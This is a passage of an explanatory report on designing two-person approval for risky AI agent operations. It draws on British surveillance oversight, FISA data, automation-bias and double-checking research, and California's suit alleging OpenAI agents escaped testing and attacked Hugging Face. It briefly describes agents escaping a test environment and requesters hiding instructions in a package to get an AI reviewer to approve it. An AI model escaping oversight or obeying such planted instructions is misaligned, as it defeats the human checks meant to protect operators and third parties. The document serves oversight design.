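Judges are rarely engineers, so the Commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel, which in 2024 had a chair and five other experts with backgrounds in universities, government and industry. Panel members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and the National Crime Agency, among others, and helped IPCO define which uses of AI it should oversee. A judge can discuss an application with the panel and with IPCO's lawyers and inspectors before deciding. In 2024, judges asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases, and approved most of them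 after the applicants supplied more information or revised the application.

The panel advises but doesn't vote, so the judges can consult people with ties to industry without giving them a say in the decision. The arrangement fails if a judge doesn't realise that an application raises a technical question, because nobody will then ask the panel.

The dispute over documents began with an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, when IPCO learned that some applications had cited papers it had never seen. Officials refused to show them to IPCO, and on 3 July 2024 the foreign secretary also refused, saying that the papers fell outside the Commissioner's remit. The Foreign Office offered a summary of the foreign secretary's conclusions instead.

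No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. He formally requested the papers under his power to compel disclosure and asked the new foreign secretary to reconsider. The Foreign Office released them in September 2024, about ten months after the inspection.

The Commissioner's legal power evidently mattered, though the change of foreign secretary may have helped as well. But IPCO found out about these papers only because the applications mentioned them, and a reviewer can't demand a document without knowing it exists. An approval package should therefore list everything its writers relied on, including documents they left out of the package, and the reviewer should decide what is relevant.

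A separate dispute concerned British agencies' requests for data from American companies, some of which hold years of stored messages for a single account. MI5 argued that the judges only had to consider whether it was right to target the person. IPCO disagreed and required every authority to tell the judges what period of stored data it wanted. A reviewer of AI tests could similarly require every package to state whether the agent has internet access and whether its safeguards are on.

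### Finding people who can judge an exploit

Few people can read an exploit and predict what it would do to a particular machine, and fewer also understand how an AI agent might use it. Many of those people work for AI developers or for the security companies that buy access from them. If the rules ignored these connections, the industry could approve its own work, but excluding everyone who has one might leave only reviewers who can't understand the package.

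One solution is to have different reviewers decide whether an address belongs to a substation, whether an exploit could crash a relay and whether a contract permits the test, since each question requires different knowledge. An expert with a conflict of interest can answer the technical question in writing and leave the approval to someone else, much as the British panel does. The decision-maker must be able to ask a second expert the same question, or the first will in effect make the decision.

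Retired testers, academics and government specialists could add to the supply of reviewers. They should declare past contracts, shares and any job they hope to get, because someone who expects to join a developer next year has almost as much reason to please it as an employee does. Job titles are weak evidence of skill, so an organisation could give each candidate an old approval package that contains a serious mistake and appoint those who find it.

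| Reviewer | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer on the same staff | Wrong addresses, faulty settings, dangerous commands | Assumptions the whole team shares | The same boss and the same deadline |
| Lawyer | Missing consent, work outside the contract | Technical errors in the plan | A client who wants to hear how to go ahead |
| Outside evaluator | Errors that insiders share, weak test results | Peculiarities of the target | The next contract, and access to the developer's models |
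| Government official | Fronts for hostile states, clashes with secret operations | Details of the target and the business | Political pressure, or an agency's own use for the capability |
| AI reviewer | Contradictions in long documents, changes between versions | Facts missing from the package, errors common to similar models | Whoever controls the model and its instructions |

A second engineer is the easiest reviewer to find, but two engineers from one team tend to make the same errors, so the other approver should come from outside the team. A lawyer should be able to veto a plan on legal grounds but is a poor substitute for a technical reviewer. A lawyer who reads in the plan that the agent can't reach the internet will assess the plan on that basis, whether or not it is true.

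Government officials are most useful in decisions about access to the most dangerous capabilities. They have less to contribute to an ordinary company's test of its own office network, and waiting for them could delay the test for weeks.

An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but a requester with access to the same model can test drafts privately until one passes. A dishonest requester can also hide instructions in the package for the model to approve it. Letting an AI reviewer raise objections that a person must answer is safer than counting it as one of the two approvers. IPCO, which is exploring AI tools for its own work, has taken a similar position, promising to keep a human involved and not to hand its decisions to the tools.

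### Two reviewers for the power company

The approvers in the power company's test have so far been a manager at the security firm and a control engineer at the power company. The engineer is a good choice, but the manager is a weaker one because the firm earns its fee only if the test goes ahead, and a manager may not be able to read the agent's settings. The manager should still sign for the firm, but as part of the request rather than as an approver.

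The better second reviewer is an experienced penetration tester from outside the security firm who has worked with AI agents. The power company could keep a list of about six such people, none of whom has worked for the security firm or the model's developer in the past two years, and have software pick one at random. It should pay the same flat fee whether the reviewer approves or refuses. The power company could still drop testers who refuse too often, so it would be better for several power companies to share the list and the fund that pays the reviewers, with an industry body running both. The head of operations should appoint the control engineer, because the IT manager who hired the security firm has an interest in seeing the test succeed.

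The engineer needs the actual list of addresses and should look up each one in the power company's own records. The outside tester needs the agent's instructions, the firewall rules, the model's settings and a copy of part of the network to test the agent on. Each should record an answer before seeing the other's. They should then talk, because the engineer knows which equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic and the tester knows whether the agent is likely to send any.

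If either reviewer refuses, the refusal stands until the lead tester changes the package, and the new version goes back to the same two people. If the power company wants a way to appeal, it should name a third reviewer before the first request arrives, and its board should receive the reasons for both the refusal and any reversal. If the company later allows steps on the live breakers, the engineer and the outside tester should both be on duty that night, so that nobody has to replace them at short notice with whoever is available.

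## Rubber-stamping: how to recognise it and reduce it

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. Even a skilled and independent reviewer can stop reading the requests, and the resulting approvals look the same in the log as careful ones. People who suspect rubber-stamping usually point to a low refusal rate, but by that measure some of the best-documented second approvers in government look very weak.

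### Eight refusals in 3,036

In 2024 the judges in Britain's double lock considered 3,036 warrants for targeted equipment interference, the legal term for state hacking of particular devices. They refused eight of these, or about 0.26%, and only one of 3,059 interception warrants. IPCO counts 13 refusals and 93 requests for clarification across all the powers the judges review.

The judges may be approving requests without proper scrutiny, or officials may be sending only sound applications because they know a judge will read each one. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) took the favourable view, saying that the Commissioner "is no rubber stamp". He is a Home Office minister, and the judges review that department's warrants, so he has an interest in the system looking strict.

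The refusal rate fits either explanation because it depends on both the number of unsound warrant requests and the share of them that judges miss, and it doesn't separate the two. In this table, the numbers of unsound requests and the miss rates are invented, but both rows produce the published number of refusals.

| | Unsound warrants out of 3,036 | Share the judges miss | Refused | Wrongly approved |
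|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful applicants and judges | 10 | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| Careless applicants and judges | 400 | 98% | 8 | 392 |

The judges could even have been wrong to refuse the eight warrants. The trend in refusals over time is just as hard to interpret. If judges became stricter, refusals would probably rise for a few months and then fall as the agencies learned what the judges wanted. Refusals would also fall if the judges became tired.

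A reviewer who refuses nothing can still be part of a serious check. In undercover policing, a judge must approve any officer's deployment that lasts beyond 12 months. IPCO lists 482 such renewals from 2020 to 2024 and no refusals. But before each renewal, its inspectors examine the operation and write a report. Police may correct or abandon weak cases at that stage, before they reach the judge.

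### What the American surveillance court changes

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence in the United States, has also been accused of rubber-stamping. In 2013 it acknowledged approving 99% of wiretap applications (Connecticut Public, 2013). But it explained in a letter to senators that the government often altered an application, or never formally filed it, after learning that a judge would not approve it. The court's involvement led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months that year.

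The court's approval rate for 2025 depends heavily on whether one counts final applications or drafts. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified the proposed orders in eight. However, the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the courts' administrators count the outcomes of these drafts. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. It therefore did not grant 39% of them as proposed.

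The 39% includes some small corrections, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a shorter time limit or an extra reporting requirement as a modification, along with changes to who or what the government may target. The Office doesn't count cases in which the court's questions led the government to add facts to its application but left the proposed order unchanged, so the figure leaves out some of the court's influence.

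By the same method, the court changed or refused part of about 26% of such applications in 2024. The court may have become stricter in 2025, or the applications may have got worse, and the rate of changes doesn't show which. Somebody must have read the drafts that the court changed, which rules out the crudest form of rubber-stamping, but it isn't certain that anyone read the other 157.

The discussions that improve an application may also make the reviewer less independent. A reviewer who has spent a week helping to fix a request may find it hard to refuse it. Connecticut Public noted that the 2013 letter left the court open to the charge of working "hand in glove" with government lawyers.

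An organisation that approves AI operations could keep the first version of every package and record who asked for each change. In the power company example, the control engineer might ask the lead tester to remove two substation addresses before approving the test. A log of only the final version would show an immediate approval and omit the removal of the addresses, the engineer's most useful contribution.

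### Returned requests for phone records

British authorities also request communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what was said. IPCO staff, not judges, decide most of these requests. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions. They rejected 65 applications (0.02%) but returned 29,129 (9%) for more work, and authorised the other 291,345.

Reviewers most often returned applications because the applicant had not shown why the data was necessary (8,320 times). They cited proportionality 5,710 times. But in 4,704 instances the applicant had wrongly ticked a box or left one blank. Reviewers can find such errors without considering whether the police should have the data, so an organisation should count returns for clerical errors separately.

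IPCO uses the number of returns to illustrate how closely its staff examine applications. It also says that applications have generally improved over the longer term. The share returned fell from 10.6% in 2020 to 7.7% in 2023, then rose to 9.1% in 2024. IPCO attributes the rise partly to more complex requests and a wider definition of communications data. These explanations may all be right, but if a fall is taken as evidence of better applications and a rise as evidence of closer scrutiny, the return rate cannot be used to detect poor reviewing.

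IPCO's report for 2025 appeared on 29 October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the report's total of 349,097 communications data applications, of which staff authorised 316,961. That is 91%, up from 89% the year before. The small rise could reflect better applications or less demanding reviewers.

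### Why careful reviewers stop looking

Reviewers tend to miss bad cases more often when those cases are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in experiments where people searched pictures for particular objects. People who keep finding nothing probably come to expect nothing and end each search sooner. Reading a warrant or a test plan is different from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the conditions for it are present. The judges refused about one hacking warrant in 380, which is fewer than one refusal per judge in 2024.

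A heavy caseload leaves less time for each decision. IPCO's table for 2024 lists about 7,900 items that judges considered, and they also reviewed 3,265 statements justifying requests for data from American companies. The judges now work a total of 1,040 days a year, so the same caseload would give each judge nearly 11 items per working day, or about 40 minutes per item in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. That may be more than enough for a simple renewal but far too little for a new hacking technique, and the judges also have other duties.

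Urgency makes rubber-stamping worse, and applicants can create urgency by the way they label requests. IPCO aims to decide urgent communications data requests within six hours, while ordinary ones can wait until the next working day or longer. It found that police were misusing the urgent grade, which strained its staff and threatened to undermine the system of priorities. Marking a request as urgent had no downside for the applicant. An organisation could require a manager to sign each claim of urgency, and check a month later whether anyone had used the result within the six hours.

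In 2024, 565 of the 3,028 approvals for hacking warrants were urgent, almost one in five. The judge reviews urgent approvals afterwards, so a refusal can mean stopping colleagues in the middle of their work, which is harder than asking them to wait.

People who approve many similar requests can also start to treat approval as paperwork. British police forces often pay informants who receive state benefits. Declaring the payment could expose the informant, so a force can authorise them not to declare it, which would otherwise be a crime. Forces issue many nearly identical authorisations of this type. IPCO found some renewals with no evidence that anyone had repeated the permissions and limits to the informant, and warned forces against treating the authorisations as "an administrative process only".

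AI coding agents can produce this kind of repetition within minutes. Many ask the user for permission before they edit a file or run a command. Most requests are harmless and look much alike, and the user wants the work finished. After approving a hundred of them, a user may approve the next one without reading it. As in AWS's record of votes, a response time of a second or two is stronger evidence of this than a high approval rate, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything.

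Having the agent ask for approval less often should reduce rubber-stamping, provided the software limits what the agent can do without approval. A developer could let the agent edit files freely inside a sealed environment and require approval only before it deletes data or contacts an outside machine. The remaining requests would be more varied, and each would matter more.

People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially one that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose an AI system labels each application for a restricted model "approve" or "refuse", and mislabels 8% of the applications that should be refused. A reviewer who always follows the label will approve the same 8%, and the company will have paid for a review that changed nothing. The reviewer may even do worse with the label than without it, for instance by ignoring an odd company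 address that would otherwise have prompted a phone call.

A careful reviewer would agree with a good system most of the time, so frequent agreement isn't evidence of automation bias. The company can learn more by asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's label, then counting how often they change it and how often the change is an improvement.

### Planting bad requests

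Airports test whether screeners are paying attention with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An organisation can test its reviewers in a similar way by planting, or "seeding", bad requests among the real ones. Because it knows which requests it planted, it can measure how often reviewers miss them without guessing how many real requests were bad.

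A seeded request for an AI operation might include a substation's address, a consent letter that expired last month, or settings that combine internet access with disabled safeguards. Someone outside the review team should write the request. The approval software must cancel it after the vote, whatever the result, so that a mistaken approval never leads to a real attack.

The number of seeded requests an organisation needs depends on the difference it wants to detect. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of them and a careless one misses 40%, and that each result is independent. If a reviewer has a chance q of missing each seeded request, the chance of exactly k misses in n requests is:

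C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n requests the reviewer misses. With five seeded requests, the careful reviewer misses none with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and exactly one with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%. That leaves an 8% chance of two or more misses. The careless reviewer has a 34% chance of missing at most one. If the organisation investigates anyone who misses two or more, it will wrongly suspect 8% of careful reviewers and overlook a third of careless ones.

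The same calculation for larger numbers gives these results:

| Seeded requests | Misses that prompt an investigation | Careful reviewers wrongly suspected | Careless reviewers overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or more | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 17% |
| 15 | 4 or more | 6% | 9% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 5% |

Twenty seeded requests are therefore enough to tell a 10% miss rate from a 40% one, with about a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 10% from 20% with similar confidence would take roughly 130 requests, because the difference is smaller.

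Someone who reviews 1,000 access applications a year could check 20 seeded ones with little extra effort. In the earlier example, in which five of 1,000 requests were harmful, the seeded ones would also raise the share of bad requests from 0.5% to about 2.5%. If reviewers miss more bad requests because they seldom see one, this increase alone could make them more alert, particularly if they learn the correct answer straight after each vote.

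A team that approves ten operations a year can't use the method in this way, because the seeded requests would outnumber the real ones. The power companies that share a list of outside testers could combine their results, which would measure the testers as a group but not individually. For release decisions, executives could review old packages with a serious error added. They would know it was an exercise and would probably read more carefully than usual, so a good result would show that they can find such errors but not that they normally do.

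The results also depend on how difficult the seeded requests are. A reviewer who catches every misspelt company name may still miss a well-made shell company. Former penetration testers could write requests that resemble the best deceptions they have seen. The organisation should include some unusual but legitimate requests too, because a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

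### Written reasons and smaller caseloads

The software can require reviewers to write down what they checked before it accepts an approval. Asking for reasons only when someone refuses, as British law does with the judges, makes approval easier for a tired reviewer. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that difference.

The question put to reviewers has to be specific, or they will paste in the same answer each time. A reviewer can give a stock reply to "Explain why this test is acceptable", but has to open the list to answer "Which address on the list would cause the most damage if the agent crashed it, and how do you know?" Software can look for copied answers, but an AI system can now write a new and plausible one in seconds, so an auditor should occasionally phone a reviewer and ask about a recent case.

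Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a former judge who can block certain intelligence activities, makes few decisions and gives detailed reasons for them. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026) records 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year since the post began in 2019. The commissioner, Simon Noël, approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part. He did not approve the rest of that one because a minister had not explained how a new class of otherwise unlawful acts would comply with legal limits, or how it might affect institutions such as universities and the press.

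Noël also made 33 remarks about legal or factual concerns that were not serious enough to block approval. These remarks show more about what he examined than the approval rate does. The Canadian Press (2026) quotes him as saying that the agencies had responded to his concerns and that the process had led to "concrete improvements in oversight". This is his own assessment of his work and doesn't measure how many unlawful plans he would miss.

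A drawback of making fewer decisions is that each approval covers more. British agencies that intercept communications in bulk may examine the material only for purposes on an approved list. Nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose on that list. IPCO thinks this may mean some descriptions are too general, but accepts that agencies may need broad wording to respond quickly to a crisis. An AI developer that approves a testing firm's whole service once, instead of approving each client separately, can examine the firm more thoroughly but will know less about any particular target.

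A cap on each reviewer's caseload protects the time for each decision without making the decisions broader. The organisation has to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer reaches the cap. If the next request goes to whoever is free, it may reach someone who can't judge it. If it waits, honest applicants are delayed. IPCO has warned that with less money it might have to take longer over communications data, which would slow police investigations. Such delays would at least be visible, whereas hurried approvals might go unnoticed for years.

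Seeded requests can help to set the cap on daily cases. If reviewers miss 10% of them on days with five cases and 25% on days with fifteen, the organisation knows roughly how much the extra ten cases raise the miss rate. It would need to pool many results to establish this, since telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes well over a hundred seeded requests.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

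Applicants complain about refusals, but a mistaken approval may never come to light unless someone goes back to look for it. In one of its 393 inspections in 2024, IPCO found serious faults in an authorisation that the prison service had already obtained for intrusive surveillance, which can involve hidden devices in homes or private vehicles.

The application did not clearly describe the equipment or how the service intended to use it, and it omitted the equipment's location. It also made no provision for a malfunction or for someone switching the equipment on by accident. The secretary of state had reportedly heard some of the missing information in an oral briefing, but the rules required it in writing. Someone approving an AI agent's test could make the same mistake by relying on a reassuring telephone call with the lead tester.

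Audits can examine some approvals more closely than others. IPCO inspected all four of the 2024 authorisations that allowed police to use a child as an informant. It asks local authorities, which use their powers sparingly, for written assessments before deciding how to inspect them. An AI developer could similarly audit every approval to test critical infrastructure and a random sample of the rest.

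An audit sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon mistakes. If 2% of approvals are unsound and the auditor recognises every one in the sample, an audit of 50 approvals has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and an audit of 150 has a 95% chance. Finding nothing wrong in 50 approvals is therefore weak evidence that the rest are sound.

Auditors who know that a colleague approved a request may be inclined to agree. The organisation can instead give auditors a mix of approved, refused and seeded requests with the outcomes removed. The share of decisions that the auditor would reverse is then a fairly good measure of the original review's quality, although the auditor may have the same blind spots as the reviewer.

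| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change that needs explaining | Good applicants and careless reviewers produce the same figure |
| Requests changed after review | Whether reviewers influence the plan | Clerical corrections inflate it |
| Time before approval | Votes too fast for anyone to have read the package | A reviewer can leave the page open |
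| Miss rate on seeded requests | How often reviewers miss known faults | Seeded faults may be easier than real ones |
| Decisions an auditor would reverse | Mistakes in real cases | Auditor and reviewer may share assumptions |

Someone must also have the power to act on an audit's findings. IPCO's 2025 report disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices. Martin notes that some may hold data that GCHQ obtained under the Act that governs hacking warrants. The report does not allege that any reached an adversary. But the underlying problems had come up several years earlier, and the Commissioner was still waiting for GCHQ to establish how much it had lost.

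## How shared review weakens effort and responsibility

A reviewer who would read every page of a test plan if deciding alone may skip some pages if they know a colleague will read it too. If the test then goes wrong, each reviewer can point out that the other also approved it. Both problems are forms of diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less, or feel less answerable, because others share the task. Less careful reading makes a harmful approval more likely, and sharing the decision makes it hard to say afterwards who should answer for it.

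### The bystander experiments

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané reported the best-known test of the idea in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure, but was in fact a recording. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

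Each listener became less likely to act, but more listeners were available. If five people each independently have a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. For two people at 62%, it is 86%. The chance that someone acts would therefore have been about the same with one, two or five listeners. Dual authorisation has a similar structure because one refusal is enough to block a request, so adding a second reviewer could in principle leave protection unchanged even if each reviewer is less likely to refuse.

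Later research cast doubt on how widely the effect applies. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined decades of such experiments and found that the effect was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and more often when more people were present. Unlike bystanders, reviewers are assigned the job and have to sign their names, so experiments in which participants are told to check something are a better guide to how reviewers behave.

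### Two people watching one machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings, which they had 144 chances to do. Some worked alone, while others believed that they shared this task with a partner at the next desk and that only the pair's joint result would count.

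People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, but the difference from 112 was small enough to be due to chance. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses, chosen independently, would have covered about 137. The drop in effort therefore removed roughly half of the coverage a second person should have added. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest advantage for pairs.

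People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they felt, so an organisation probably can't rely on reviewers' own reports to find out whether they have slackened.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with a machine that sometimes failed. People who had a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and both partners together did no better than one person. If a reviewer who normally catches 80% of harmful requests slackened by the same proportion, they would catch 60% and miss 40%. That is about the miss rate at which, by the earlier calculation, two reviewers do no better than one careful reviewer.

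### Why the order of review matters

When two people review a plan in turn, each has a different excuse for skimming it. The control engineer, who goes first, may leave a doubtful address for the outside tester to query. The tester may then take the engineer's signature as proof that the address is fine, so nobody checks it.

Experiments suggest that the second person's excuse does more harm. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier studies and reports two new ones, each with about 60 people who searched mammogram-like images for rare targets.

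| Task | What the second checker knew | What the second checker did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in a document | A very reliable person had already checked it | Spent less time and missed more errors |
| Finding errors in a document | A less reliable person had already checked it | Showed no such drop |
| Checking the quality of chemicals | Nothing about the first person's results | Showed no drop in effort |
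| Checking the quality of chemicals | The ratings of a reliable partner | Checked much less |
| Searching images | Nothing about the first person's results | Showed no drop in effort |
| Searching images | Where the first person had marked targets | Searched for less time than the first person |

First checkers mostly kept up their effort. In the chemicals experiment with shared results, they worked as hard as people working alone, perhaps because they knew their partner would see their mistakes. In another study, of ultrasound images of a copper part, people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people who did not.

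A partner can also make someone work harder. Cymek notes that people may compete when others can see who did what, or try to make up for a weak colleague. In another ultrasound experiment, some second inspectors heard that a very experienced colleague had gone first, but that colleague's results included only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors found as many flaws as those who had heard nothing about their colleague. Reviewers may therefore stay more alert if they regularly see examples of what their colleagues missed. Even when second checkers slackened in the chemicals and image experiments, pairs found more than individuals did.

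The first checker may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Some students worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for three quarters of the session, then it left five defects unmarked. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

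Both groups had uncovered almost the whole surface of each board, taken their time and rated their own effort as high. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. Approval software that records which pages a reviewer opened, and for how long, would not detect this inattention. Having reviewers record their own answer before they see an AI system's label should help prevent and reveal it.

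### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses during their ordinary work on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

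Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked independently for only 36 of these, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, and in the remaining 6.5% the check was incomplete or missing. An auditor who counted only whether two nurses had taken part would have found excellent compliance. But the required checks were not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors, and each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

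Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works, but the study does suggest that voluntary checks may help. When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who ask for a check may have a particular doubt and tell their colleague where to look, or they may simply be more careful. These explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

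Other hospital studies are mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. The original researchers questioned whether the difference was clinically important. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double check caught none of the 29 errors present when it began. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that, in another simulation, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check.

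Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) review 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* and warn that double-checking may shift responsibility between the two nurses, so that each pays less attention. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a dose that a senior colleague has prepared. The same problems could easily arise at the power company. If the lead tester rings the control engineer to say that the list covers only office machines, the engineer's check is no longer independent, even if the engineer then opens the list.

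### When everyone approved and nobody is answerable

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the second form of diffusion the "problem of many hands". Many people contribute to a harmful decision, but none did or knew enough to be held fully responsible for it.

Suppose the test of the power company cuts off electricity to part of the town. The engineer approved a list with a wrong address, but believed a firewall would block anything dangerous. The outside tester approved the firewall's rules, but assumed the list was right. The lead tester copied the address from records the power company had supplied, and the model's developer had approved the security firm without knowing about this test. Each account may be true, and an investigator could find four small mistakes, none of which seems serious enough to explain the blackout. A second approval makes this worse if it only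 adds another person with a partial excuse.

Organisations can also make the opposite error and put all the blame on the last person who could have intervened. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber for inadequate safety management and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop watching. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

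A tester who clicks "allow" at midnight on an AI agent's request is in a similar position. Other people chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how many requests one tester should handle. The tester may deserve some blame for a careless click, but disciplining them leaves those decisions in place for the next person on duty.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that "Does" is a legal term for parties the state has not yet named but may add later.

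The state's complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If the state can prove these allegations, they would count against OpenAI no matter who approved the test.

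California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. By early December no court had ruled on either claim.

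A company in this position could use signed approvals as evidence that it took care. The same records could hurt it if they showed that two people approved a long plan within seconds, or that nobody acted on a reviewer's written concern. A company that advertises two-person approval but lets it become a formality could also face the claim about misleading statements.

The people who run an organisation can be sued as well as the organisation itself. In a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on its users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

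### Measured accuracy and separate answers

Telling reviewers that someone will measure their individual accuracy has the best experimental support of the common remedies. In the 2018 experiments, people who had a partner but expected individual feedback at the end checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as people working alone. These pairs did better than individuals. The laboratory sessions were short, so the effect might fade over months of routine work. An organisation could measure accuracy with seeded requests, including some legitimate ones.

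There is also fair support for having each reviewer decide before seeing the other's decision, since second checkers kept up their effort when they couldn't see the first person's results. The drawback is more false refusals. Pairs who worked separately on the image searches raised more false alarms than people working alone. Cymek also cites a study of real mammograms in which hiding the first radiologist's diagnosis from the second slightly improved detection but slightly increased false alarms.

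None of these experiments tested signed reasons, but their underlying theory suggests that signing should help, because people reduce their effort most when nobody can identify their contribution. Signed reasons also reduce the problem of many hands. An engineer who signed "I looked up all 40 addresses in the asset register on Monday" is answerable for that statement, whatever the tester did.

### Giving each reviewer a different question

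A reviewer who is the only person answering a question can't leave it to someone else. Cymek notes that people reduce their effort more when their contributions duplicate each other. This gives some indirect support for giving each reviewer different questions, but neither her experiments nor the others described here tested that arrangement.

The drawback of dividing the work is that only one person examines each part of the plan. In the earlier example, two reviewers each missed 20% of harmful requests, and with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, 8% got past both. If they split the plan between them, each would have to miss less than 8% of the faults in their own part to do better, which would be hard even with twice as much time for it. But if sharing has already made them careless and each misses 40%, then 22% get past both at the same correlation, and a specialist solely responsible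 for a part could plausibly miss less than that. A strict division also removes the protection against a dishonest reviewer, since a tester who has taken a bribe can approve a faulty firewall without a second reviewer.

In a better design, both reviewers consider the same danger but examine different evidence. In the power company's test, the worst outcome is that the agent reaches the equipment that opens and closes breakers. The engineer could check the company's records to see which machines on the list have any connection to that equipment, while the tester could run a trial to see what the agent's machine can reach with the firewall on. Neither reviewer can copy the other's answer, and either answer is enough to stop the test. A fault in the records might still show up in the trial, or vice versa.

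Some faults will fall outside both reviewers' questions. For example, neither of these questions would reveal that one of the listed servers belongs to a cloud provider that never consented. Someone therefore has to write the questions, check that each has a named person answering it, and ask both reviewers whether they noticed anything worrying outside their own part.

### One accountable owner

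That person could also answer for the whole operation. In August 2026, after a test by Britain's AI Security Institute had reached real systems, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, argued in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that every AI agent should have an owner who is responsible for what it does. He borrows a comparison from the military analyst Jack Watling. A commander who bombs a building full of civilians by mistake is responsible for it, and would be equally responsible after sending in a swarm of robots. The institute accepted this kind of responsibility for its test, although Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models.

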